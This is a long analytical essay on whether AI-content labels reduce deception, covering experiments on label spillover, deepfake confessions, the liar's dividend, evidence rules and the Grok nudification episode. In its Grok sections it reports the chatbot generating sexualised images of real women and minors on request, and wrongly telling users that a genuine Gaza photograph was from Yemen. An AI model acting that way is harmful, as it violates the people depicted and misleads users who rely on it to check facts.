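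According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, the warnings in their first experiment lowered belief in marked headlines by about 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in unmarked headlines by about 0.011. When the researchers added "Verified" labels to some true headlines, the effect on unmarked headlines disappeared, presumably because participants no longer took a missing warning as approval. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even when participants receive an explanation of how the labelling works.

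The equivalent for AI labels is the implied authenticity effect, which worried Senator Becker in California. An older finding suggests that people judge origin by comparison. When Jakesch and colleagues presented human-written Airbnb profiles as AI-written, readers trusted the profiles less only if they believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles.

Pawelczyk and colleagues left half of the AI images in their German experiment unlabelled, mainly to test whether labelling some images makes people believe the unlabelled ones more. Seeing labels elsewhere raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a fifth of the 0.091 by which the "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the images that carried it. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, though the second figure could be due to chance. The experiment was too small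 to show whether the two increases differ. The difference matters because more trust in real photographs is a benefit, while more trust in unlabelled fakes is the harm that people worry about.

Other tests have had mixed results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi included a group that saw labels on only half of the AI-written headlines, and found no such effect. Perhaps readers expect a photograph's origin to prove something, but don't expect that of a headline.

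The German figures allow a rough estimate of how many fakes a platform has to label. If a share $f$ of fakes carry labels, average belief in fakes changes by

$$-0.091f + 0.019(1 - f),$$

which is zero when $f$ is about 17%. Below that, the extra trust in unlabelled fakes would outweigh the doubt about labelled ones. The threshold is probably too high for a platform with few labels, since people who rarely see a label have less reason to draw conclusions from a missing one.

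The spillover also makes it matter more which items are labelled. If unlabelled items gain $s$ points of belief whether they are true or false, discernment changes by $(d + s)(f - t)$ instead of $d(f - t)$. On a 100-point scale, the German estimates are 9.1 for $d$ and 1.9 for $s$. If labels reached 10% of false items and 30% of true ones, discernment would fall by 2.2 points, and average belief in the false items would rise by 0.8 points despite the labels. If those percentages were reversed, the spillover would add to the gain in discernment.

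In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, such as an old photograph with a new caption. The researchers found no evidence that this effect was weaker among participants for whom every AI image was labelled and every label was correct. People may have thought the platform was checking claims, or they may have been so alert to AI that they forgot about older kinds of deception. Even a perfect AI labelling system would give no warning about a recaptioned photograph or the looped clip of President Biden.

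### When people know that labels can be wrong

Participants in this experiment used labels to judge claims even when many of the labels were wrong. The groups that saw labels had read beforehand that the platform's system labels images that "might" be AI-generated. In the group with deliberate errors, a third of the AI images had no label and a third of the human-made images had a false one. The missing labels made false claims with unlabelled AI images more believable. Similarly, Altay and Gilardi found that human-written headlines with a false AI label received the usual penalty.

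People also seem unable to tell how often labels are wrong. In the group with errors, 72% said they had noticed AI images without labels, as did 67.3% of the group in which every AI image had a label. About half of the second group also thought some human-made images had been wrongly labelled, though none had. People still relied on the system over 24 posts with many errors, although most participants expected mistakes to destroy trust in it. Mistakes might do so over a longer period.

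In *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) had language models play 50 invented people answering a draft questionnaire about AI misinformation. When asked how much AI content they saw, one simulated person who knew little about AI answered "rarely" because they might not recognise it, while one who knew a lot answered "often". A survey therefore shouldn't simply ask this question, because the answers mix up how much AI content people encounter with how much they can spot.

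That criticism of the question is useful, and the tool is designed to produce such criticisms. But the simulated answers are not evidence of what the public believes, because no member of the public gave them. The human participants in the main user study were 12 researchers who tried the tool on their own projects, and the work did not test labels on people. The simulated answers therefore can't be combined with the results from Germany, Britain or the United States, even though the questionnaire covers the same subject.

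### Is there a right to know?

Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* that AI labels encourage people to confuse synthetic content with disinformation, though the use of AI does not show whether a statement is true or whether its author meant to deceive. They also think a yes-or-no label misdescribes most real work. A newsroom might use AI to transcribe an interview, summarise background documents and suggest headlines, while editors choose, rewrite and check everything. It is hard to say which part of the result the label would describe.

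Their most striking example is *Hypnocracy*, a book that the Italian writer Andrea Colamedici published under an invented name. He later revealed that he had produced parts of it with ChatGPT and Claude and mixed them into his own writing so thoroughly that nobody could tell which parts were his. Germani and Spitale would rather have authors explain how they used AI and take responsibility for the result. They accept watermarks for detecting fully automated output, such as spam from bots.

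The experiments support part of this criticism. True content loses credibility when labeled, and readers imagine more automation than there was. But people don't treat "AI-generated" as equivalent to "false". The "AI" label in the headline experiment had less than a third of the effect of the "False" label, and a penalty of under three percentage points is unlikely to ruin an honest publisher.

The harm to the person who discloses may be more serious. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI lost trust, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Where labels depend on self-disclosure, this gives honest users a reason not to disclose. Explaining why AI was used may soften the reaction. In another study that LeeYouk describes, people responded more favourably to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it used them to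 protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to save money. Even then, people trusted the organisation somewhat less than one that used photographs.

Defenders of labels can reply that people have a right to know where content came from, whether or not knowing helps them judge what is true. *Labeling AI-Generated Content* distinguishes the goal of telling viewers how something was made from the goal of reducing deception. Someone who buys a hand-thrown pot wants to know that a potter made it, even if a factory-made pot would hold water just as well. On this view, a reader who thinks less of a true article after learning that AI wrote it has made a free choice with correct information, and hiding that information to prevent the choice would be condescending.

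There is evidence for this defence too. Participants told Wittenberg and colleagues that the "AI-Generated" label was considerably more helpful than a "Misleading" label for understanding how an image was made. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, three quarters of the participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5% were against. In focus groups beforehand, most people had wanted labels on all AI images, partly because they found it hard to decide which ones were harmless.

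A right to know is a good reason to label AI content, but it isn't evidence that labels reduce fraud or misinformation, which depends on what people do with the information. If the aim is to give readers a correct belief about origin, a two-word label that makes them think no human was involved partly fails, and an explanation of what AI did would serve them better. The implied authenticity effect also undermines this aim, because a viewer who takes an unlabelled AI image for a photograph is wrong about its origin.

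## Harm from content known to be synthetic

A label can correct a mistake about where content came from, but some harms don't depend on that mistake. Someone who accepts that a video is fake may still be influenced by it. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image can be hurt even if nobody thinks it is a real photograph. Some political images aren't presented as real in the first place.

### Fake confessions that still count against people

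Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a warning cancels the effect of a fake confession. In their first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret, in which a fictional local official admits taking a bribe. The researchers had swapped another man's face onto the actor who spoke the lines. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

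Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty, on a scale whose midpoint was "impossible to say", and explained the rating. A third experiment, with British participants, used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. The table shows how many people judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Confession drowned out | Fake, no warning | Fake, specific warning | Warned and thought it was fake |
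|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, November 2022 | 12.0% | Not tested | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| Official, April 2023 | 10.4% | 86.5% | 47.1% | 44.7% |
| Influencer, September 2024 | Not tested | 87.5% | 56.0% | 50.0% |

In April 2023 the audible confession raised the share by 76 points without a warning and by 37 points with one, so the warning removed about half of the video's influence. At that rate, a fake that reaches 2,100 warned viewers does about as much damage as one that reaches 1,000 unwarned viewers. A news programme that replays a fake to debunk it could therefore still do harm. The estimate is rough because the warned group had only 34 people, and the true share for warned viewers could plausibly be from 30% to 65%.

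The last column covers people who said afterwards that they thought the video was a deepfake. In April 2023, it includes some who had read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. About half of the people in this column still relied on the confession, so distrust of the warning can't explain the result.

Their judgements were milder than the percentages suggest. In April 2023 the average rating was close to "probably yes" without a warning and between "impossible to say" and "maybe yes" with one. The suspicion that remained after a warning may still be enough to harm someone in public life. In the first experiment, warned viewers also thought Carter less suitable for public office than the control group did.

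The main reason for doubt is that Carter is fictional. People asked whether he is guilty may treat the video as part of the story, and so judge him by it even though they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky admit that they can't rule this out, though no participant's written explanation suggested this confusion.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in two much larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read an account of a hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. The warning described the content as "likely to be false", which goes further than the law requires of a label, and it stayed on the screen alone for at least five seconds. It lowered judgements of the politician's guilt, but warned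 viewers still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video did.

In the second experiment, some participants also heard a voiceover that described the witness as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The voiceover and the warning together cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with an unwarned video that introduced her as a respected doctor. These stories were fictional too, so the experiments don't fully resolve the doubt about Carter.

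Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in a story. They want to know who drove the car, and the fake accusation is the only answer they have. If that is right, a correction that named the real driver should work better than any label, but the experiments didn't test this.

Other studies disagree about how long the damage lasts. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that fact-checks did not repair all of the harm to the politicians in the videos. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes planted false memories of political scandals and in some cases reduced voting intention by up to 20%. But a follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories after the researchers had explained the deception. So the influence can be undone, but a label probably isn't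 enough, because a short notice beside a video is a far weaker correction than a full explanation from the people who made the fake.

### Persuasive text with an AI label

Labelling a text as AI-generated may not make it any less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues mainly studied persuasion, though they also found that their labels did not change judgements of accuracy. In July 2024, their participants rated their support for one of four policies from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it written by GPT-4o, and rated their support again. Some were told that "an expert AI model" had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

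The message raised support by 9.74 points on average. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the message persuaded people who saw the label about as much as people who didn't. The difference was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label could have reduced the average effect by at most about 1.7 points, less than a fifth.

The researchers made persuasion easier by choosing policies on which few people have firm views, such as paying college athletes. The word "expert" may have made the AI label more flattering than "AI-generated" alone. Everyone read a message, so some of the rise may have come from answering the same question twice. Older participants did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about three points.

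Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people are less persuaded by text they know is AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one in which people found arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than the same arguments labelled as human-written, especially when the supposed human was an expert. In another, messages matched to the reader's personality remained almost as persuasive when readers knew that AI had written them.

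Persuasion that survives a label may not be a harm. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages, and a sound argument for paying college athletes is sound whoever wrote it, so a reader who ignores the label may be reasoning well. A fake confession is different because a confession is evidence only if the man really said the words. The results for text would be more troubling if they also held for false or manipulative messages, but the experiment didn't include any.

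### Sexual images and the Grok episode

Labeling a fake nude as synthetic addresses only part of the harm to the woman it depicts. The label can stop an employer or relative from believing the picture is real and thinking worse of her. But she already knows it is fake, and she objects to someone making a sexual display of her face and body without her consent. The label does nothing about her humiliation, her loss of control over her own image, or any threat the maker may intend.

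A label would sometimes tell viewers little they don't already know, as happened with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network, X. In December 2025 xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images, and people began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. Grok's account on X created and shared such pictures, so viewers could tell from the account's name that AI had made them.

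The research group AI Forensics studied the images using 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, according to Computer Weekly. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people presented as women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, a figure from a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and not an official count. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that some people are also suing, alleging that Grok made naked images from photographs of them as children.

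The authorities reacted within weeks. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. On 12 January 2026 Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into whether X had protected people from illegal content. Three days later X told Ofcom it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but kept the investigation open.

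Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) sets out Virginia's allegations, which no court has yet tested. Virginia contends that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards and instructed Grok to "assume good intent". The state argues that limiting image generation to paying users "simply made that generation profitable". It also alleges that users could still make sexualised images through a separate app and website after X announced its restrictions. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported an investigation that found explicit AI images still on the service.

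The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replies that such images are abhorrent, that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and that the people who make the images should be prosecuted. It has sued at least three times over alleged abuse by users. The first lawsuit was against a South Carolina man (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). The British MP Jess Asato instead holds the company responsible, and has asked the High Court to make it build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

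Both sides are arguing about what Grok should refuse to make and who should be held responsible when it doesn't refuse. The attacker in this threat model is an ordinary user who doesn't try to hide that the picture is AI-generated. The harm begins when Grok generates the picture, so marking the finished file comes too late to prevent it.

The Digital Services Act already required X to look for risks of this kind, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The European Commission is investigating, and Vergnolle described the outcome as still open in early December 2026. She doubts that new laws are the best answer while regulators aren't enforcing the existing ones.

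### Laws aimed at the act

Several newer laws depend on whether the person in the picture consented, not on what viewers believe. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The law applies only after publication, so the victim must first discover the image, and many people can see it in 48 hours. The law also does not make it a crime to create an image and keep it private.

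The EU's ban on nudification tools is meant to act before anyone makes the picture. It has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban comes from the AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose recitals class intimate material made without consent as "sexual violence and abuse". Michael McNamara, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the law, said the purpose of the apps was "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" real people, according to the Parliament's press notice *AI Act*. Neither description of the harm mentions deception.

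The ban prohibits supplying AI systems intended to make such material, as well as general-purpose image tools that foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. The examples of safeguards in the recitals include training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse, but not labels or watermarks. A provider whose tool is meant for intimate images must have a reliable way to collect the consent of the person depicted.

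The ban covers only realistic depictions, but it defines realism differently from the rules on labelling deepfakes. A depiction counts as realistic if the person's face, voice or body looks or sounds credible, however absurd the setting. A realistic nude of a politician on the moon would therefore be banned, even though an impossible scene can fall outside the labelling rules. This difference makes sense if the ban is meant to protect the person depicted, while the label is for the viewer's protection.

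It doesn't cover partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity, so it probably excludes many of the pictures in "minimal attire" that AI Forensics counted. It also doesn't cover cartoonish sexual images, however degrading they are. And because the AI Act's duties for deployers don't extend to purely personal use, a private individual who makes a fake nude of a former partner probably faces more legal risk from criminal law than from the Act.

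According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark AI output. The difference suggests that lawmakers consider breaking the ban the more serious offence.

In 2025 Denmark's government proposed a broader approach, a change to copyright law that would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice that others had shared without consent. The right would cover more than sexual images. It would help a person whose cloned voice is used to sell a product, even if the voice is labelled as synthetic. The proposal made an exception for parody and satire, which leaves courts to decide which imitations qualify.

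### Political imagery that never claimed to be real

In February 2025 President Trump posted an AI video of Gaza rebuilt as a luxury resort with a giant golden statue of him. After nationwide protests against him that October, he posted another in which he wears a crown, flies a fighter jet and dumps brown sludge on demonstrators. Viewers don't need a label to know that these events didn't happen. The man who made the Gaza video later said he had meant it as satire. Trump used it for a different purpose, but an "AI" label would have been equally accurate in both cases.

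Such images can ridicule opponents, flatter a leader or make a policy look glamorous, as posters and cartoons did long before AI. There is little evidence that the images change anyone's mind. The experiments on fake confessions don't help much, because Clark and Lewandowsky deliberately avoided satire. They thought people might respond differently to satirical and serious fakes.

The evidence that people will share content they think is synthetic is somewhat better. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked 785 people, mostly from the United States, India and Singapore, about 8,925 unlabelled posts. People were generally less willing to share a post the more they suspected it was AI-made. But the researchers picked out 50 posts that participants were about 90% sure were AI-made and still wanted to share, rating their willingness at 0.65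 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Another 50 posts that seemed just as likely to be AI-made averaged 0.05. The posts people were more willing to share had more emotional impact, and their words and pictures fitted together better.

This result shows that recognising a post as AI-generated doesn't always put people off sharing it. It doesn't show that such posts spread widely, because participants only stated an intention to share. Only three to five people rated each post, so among thousands of posts a few dozen would reach a high average partly by luck.

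Even if openly synthetic propaganda works, a legal remedy would be hard to justify. Democracies protect political mockery and exaggeration, and a law that suppressed the video of the jet would also threaten satirists who mock Trump. The EU's labelling rules exempt plainly impossible scenes and require less of obvious satire, which seems right. Opponents can answer such a video with criticism or a video of their own.

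### What defenders of labelling can reply

Labels were meant to prevent deception, so it is largely unfair to blame them for the harms of sexual imagery and open propaganda. That defence is weaker for the fake confession, which is the kind of content deepfake labels are for. The EU's lawmakers named manipulation and damage to democratic processes among their concerns, and a labelled fake of a candidate can still contribute to both. A warning that removes half of a fake's influence is well worth having, but it would be a mistake to leave a labelled fake in circulation on the assumption that it is harmless. Clark and Lewandowsky think regulators should consider removing or prohibiting such videos. That may suit a fabricated confession but would be excessive for a parody.

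Defenders can also point to other laws that deal with these harms. Those laws increasingly cover intimate images, though Grok's users made them in large numbers while the Digital Services Act was already in force. They offer less protection against a labelled video that makes an honest official look corrupt. Defamation law may help the official eventually, but a lawsuit is slow and expensive, and whoever posted the video will argue that viewers could see from the label that they shouldn't believe it.

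Marks might also help investigators trace an abusive image to its source. They can often show which tool made it, which could matter under the EU's new ban because a provider's liability can depend on what its system repeatedly produces. If a fake nude with an intact watermark circulates in a school's group chat, the victim's lawyer knows which company to contact. But European marks deliberately leave out the user's identity, so the lawyer would need the company's records to find out who made the image. Operators of apps built to undress people also have a strong incentive to omit the mark.

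## Real recordings dismissed as fake

AI can also help people escape blame for things they did by letting them dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* (2019). They argued that it grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger of deepfakes. A campaign that warns people about fake videos therefore also helps anyone embarrassed by a genuine one.

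### When the deceiver is the one who says "fake"

Most labelling rules assume that an attacker shows people a fake and that a warning protects them. In cases of the liar's dividend, the attacker instead dismisses a genuine recording as fake. This takes no AI tool or technical skill, but the audience must be willing to doubt the recording. If the denial works, voters may keep supporting a corrupt official, or a jury may disregard genuine evidence. Chesney and Citron also expected some news organisations to hesitate before reporting real, disturbing events, for fear that the footage was fake.

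Marks on AI content do little to help show that a recording is real, because many fakes have no mark either. An accurate mark can even help someone dismiss real evidence. If a witness uses AI to sharpen a dark photograph of a politician taking a bribe, an "AI info" label gives the politician an excuse to call the whole picture fake.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the dividend as a probability. It is the doubt that a reasonable viewer still has about a genuine recording after a detector has found nothing wrong with it. Suppose viewers believe that a share $p$ of political recordings are fake, and the detector catches a share $s$ of fakes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of genuine recordings. The remaining doubt is then

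$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

A detector might catch 80% of fakes and wrongly flag 5% of genuine recordings. Viewers who think 5% of political recordings are fake would logically put the chance that a recording is fake at 1.1% after it passes the detector. If they think 30% are fake, that chance rises to 8.3%. This doubt depends on how common viewers believe fakes are, so it can grow even if the number of fakes stays the same.

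Real audiences are less methodical and also consider who posted the recording, whom it hurts and whether they like that person. Experiments are therefore a better guide to how much someone gains by falsely claiming that a real recording is fake.

### What a false denial gains

The main evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments conducted with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds, while others read a transcript. The politicians were two Democrats, Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, and two Republicans, Tim James and Todd Akin, according to the *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"*. None was in office or running for it.

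The researchers then showed most participants a response that the politician had never made. One false denial appealed to general uncertainty. Williamson's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* summarizes it as "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". The other rallied supporters against the politician's enemies, along the lines of "my opponents would say anything to hurt me". A control group saw no response. Everyone then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

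Two of the experiments, with 2,503 and 4,432 people, compared text with video. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each denial raised support compared with silence.

| Evidence of the scandal | Denial that appeals to uncertainty | Denial that blames opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Video, February 2021 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Text, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
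| Video, November 2022 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

When a scandal was reported in text, a single short denial helped the politician substantially. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal with no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. The denials worked even on supporters of the opposing party.

The denials mostly failed against video, with one exception in the later experiment. That exception fits Chesney and Citron's theory, since by then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in 2021. But the researchers also ran that experiment just after the 2022 elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger, and recruited participants from a different online panel. They couldn't tell which of these differences mattered.

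The experiments therefore support the liar's dividend most strongly for written reports of what a politician said, which people have always been able to invent without AI. A third experiment, with 2,996 people, compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The appeal to uncertainty beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its lead over the plain denial, 0.06, could be due to chance. Perhaps politicians gain no more by calling a report fake today than they once did by simply denying it. Plain denials may also work better now that people expect misinformation, but the experiment couldn't test this.

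It is also unclear whether the denials work by changing what people believe. When Schiff and colleagues asked directly whether the politician had "really said" the words, 44% of people who saw no response from the politician thought so, compared with about 35% of those who read a denial. The earlier experiments, which used less specific questions, found no clear drop in belief. Some voters may accept that the politician said it and still admire them for fighting back.

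### Newer evidence on video

Those experiments were run before realistic video generators became everyday tools. *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports another video test, run in early 2024 with 182 people, mostly German students. Participants watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and imagined seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

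On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians who falsely called the video a deepfake scored 4.39 and 4.07, while those who apologised scored 2.97 and 3.01. The false claim also made people rate the video as more likely to have been manipulated, by about one point on another seven-point scale. This is the clearest sign so far that people will discount genuine video because the person in it says it is fake.

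However, the experiment had no condition in which the politician said nothing. An apology concedes that the footage is real, so part of the gap probably comes from the harm done by apologising. Consistent with this, the researchers could attribute only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point advantage in leadership ratings, about a sixth, to participants thinking the video was fake. The German students also knew little about these politicians, and voters at home may be harder to persuade, or easier if they are loyal supporters.

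People other than the person shown in a recording can also dismiss it as fake. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch people an authentic video in which Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU official, called for joint action on climate change. Some then read a bogus fact-check that called the video a deepfake by the "climate lobby", and others read one that said only that it contained inaccurate claims. Both fact-checks made people find the video less credible, and the effect lasted at least three days. In a pretest with 108 people, participants rated the video's credibility at 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check and 3.78 with the deepfake accusation.

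Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, but it reduced their confidence in the video about as much. An accusation apparently doesn't have to convince people to raise doubts. Neither accusation changed support for the EU's climate policy, so viewers can lose confidence in a recording without changing their view of the policy it concerns.

### Warnings that spill over onto real video

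In two experiments in 2020, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found that warnings about deepfakes made people doubt genuine video even when nobody had denied it (*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, 2022). This is what we would expect if general awareness of deepfakes feeds the liar's dividend. The warning appeared above a video and said that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. It didn't say whether the video below was fake.

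In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw a real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. On a seven-point scale, the warning raised people's belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, but the warning didn't help people tell the real recording from the deepfake.

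The second experiment used only genuine footage of a real politician. In a 2002 debate Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position in his party. The researchers showed the clip to 1,925 people who knew he was a Republican. Of those who received no warning, 24.2% thought the clip was a deepfake, compared with 34.6% of those who received a true but vague warning. The warning also reduced the share who correctly said that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

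The effect may be smaller outside an experiment, where people seldom read a warning seconds before watching a clip, though they may see many such warnings over the years. Ternovski and colleagues caution that other kinds of education might work better, and there is some support for this. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reports that both written information and interactive games improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. But a lesson that helps people catch more fakes can also make them reject more genuine videos, so any such programme should be tested on both fake and genuine videos.

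A platform that accurately labels specific fakes may do less harm to trust in real footage than one that warns everyone that anything could be fake. In the German experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, labels on some AI images slightly raised belief in the real photographs around them.

### Real footage that people called fake

In January 2019 the government of Gabon released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had not appeared in public for months. Some people said it was a deepfake. Soldiers then attempted a coup, which failed. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) reports that the military believed the video was fake and that Bongo later confirmed it was real. The soldiers may have had other reasons to act, but the case shows that doubt about a genuine recording can have serious consequences, even when the people who call it fake are sincere, as they may have been here.

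A case from Sudan is closer to Chesney and Citron's theory. In 2023 someone leaked a recording in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and others made damaging remarks about the country's 2018 revolution. Ardol said in a statement that the recording was AI-generated and noted that samples of the speakers' voices were publicly available. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, concludes that the recording was authentic. Of 105 of the most popular comments on Ardol's statement, just over 91% expressed distrust of the statement and 1.9% expressed acceptance.

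So the denial seems to have failed, at least among people who commented. They can't be taken to represent the Sudanese public, since popular comments tend to come from people with strong views. Many thought the recording's overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang were too complicated for AI. That was a fair argument in 2023, but it gets weaker as voice generators improve. Others had a low opinion of Ardol, and a better-liked politician might have had more success with the same denial.

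Mohamed found that people also relied on reputation when the recording really was fake. In March 2024 an Israeli presenter shared an AI-made recording of Sudan's army chief apparently discussing an attack on civilians. Most of the popular comments expressed distrust of the post, but only about a tenth of the reasons given concerned AI, while 37% concerned the presenter's motives. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes a similar pattern in experiments with 5,724 Americans, who were more likely to doubt a scandal that hurt their own party, whatever the evidence for it.

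In September 2025, reporters asked President Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of an upstairs window at the White House. His staff had already indicated that the video was real and showed maintenance work, but Trump said it was probably AI. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. The incident was trivial, but politicians rarely speak so openly about dismissing real events as fake.

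Small technical flaws can also make genuine footage look suspicious. In March 2022 a real video of Vladimir Putin had a glitch as his hand moved towards a microphone, and supporters of Ukraine took this as proof of a deepfake. In Pennsylvania, police accused a woman of making a deepfake of teenage cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation, and the officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye".

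Detection software can also mistake real images for fakes, and its errors can seem more authoritative than a person's. In October 2023 Israel's government published a photograph of the burned body of a child killed in the Hamas attack. Social media users shared a result from a free online detector that called the picture AI-generated, although Hany Farid, an expert on image forensics, found no sign that it was. People who wanted to deny the killing could then cite the result as if it were scientific evidence.

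People also use chatbots as fact-checkers, and chatbots can wrongly discredit real images. In August 2025, users asked Grok about a news agency's photograph of a starving girl in Gaza. Grok wrongly answered that the picture came from Yemen and was several years old. Although it didn't call the photograph synthetic, its answer had a similar effect, because a real picture lost its value as evidence. A watermark detector with a strict threshold is less likely to make this kind of error. A chatbot without access to one can only judge how the picture looks or search for similar ones, but may answer just as confidently.

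### The same denial in court

Courts have more ways to test a denial than social media users do. A false denial on social media carries little risk, but a court can order someone to answer under oath, when lying can be perjury. In 2023 Tesla was defending a lawsuit in California over a fatal crash, and the family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements praising the company's driver-assistance system. Tesla's lawyers replied that he was a frequent target of deepfakes, so they couldn't vouch for the recordings. The judge found this argument troubling because it would let any famous person disown their public remarks, and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath.

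In American federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low bar for admitting a recording. Whoever offers it must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine, such as testimony from someone who was there. The other side can still argue that it is fake, and the jury decides. Merely pointing out that deepfakes exist shouldn't keep a recording out, but a lawyer may be able to make jurors doubt it.

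The committee that advises on these rules has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), for such claims. A party that objects to a recording would first have to present evidence that AI fabricated it. If it did, the other party would then have to show that the recording was more likely genuine than not. In 2025 the committee kept the draft in reserve instead of proposing it, partly because courts had seen few disputes of this kind.

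The draft is a sensible compromise because it would stop a lawyer from making the other side pay for a forensic expert just by saying "deepfake", but still allow honest objections. Courts need to hear those objections, because in September 2025 a California judge threw out a housing case after the plaintiffs submitted a deepfake of a witness. The draft's main weakness is that a wealthy defendant can probably find an expert to raise some doubt about a bystander's phone video, and the bystander may not be able to afford one in reply.

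Since 2017, Rule 902 has let a qualified person certify in writing, instead of testifying in court, that a copy matches the data on a device, normally by comparing cryptographic hashes. The certification shows that the copy is exact, but not that the original recorded a real event.

### Who could prove that a recording is real?

The obvious remedy is evidence that a recording is real, such as the digital signatures that California will require new cameras and phones to offer from 2028. A valid signature can't rule out a staged scene or a photograph of a screen, but it makes an unsupported denial much harder to maintain.

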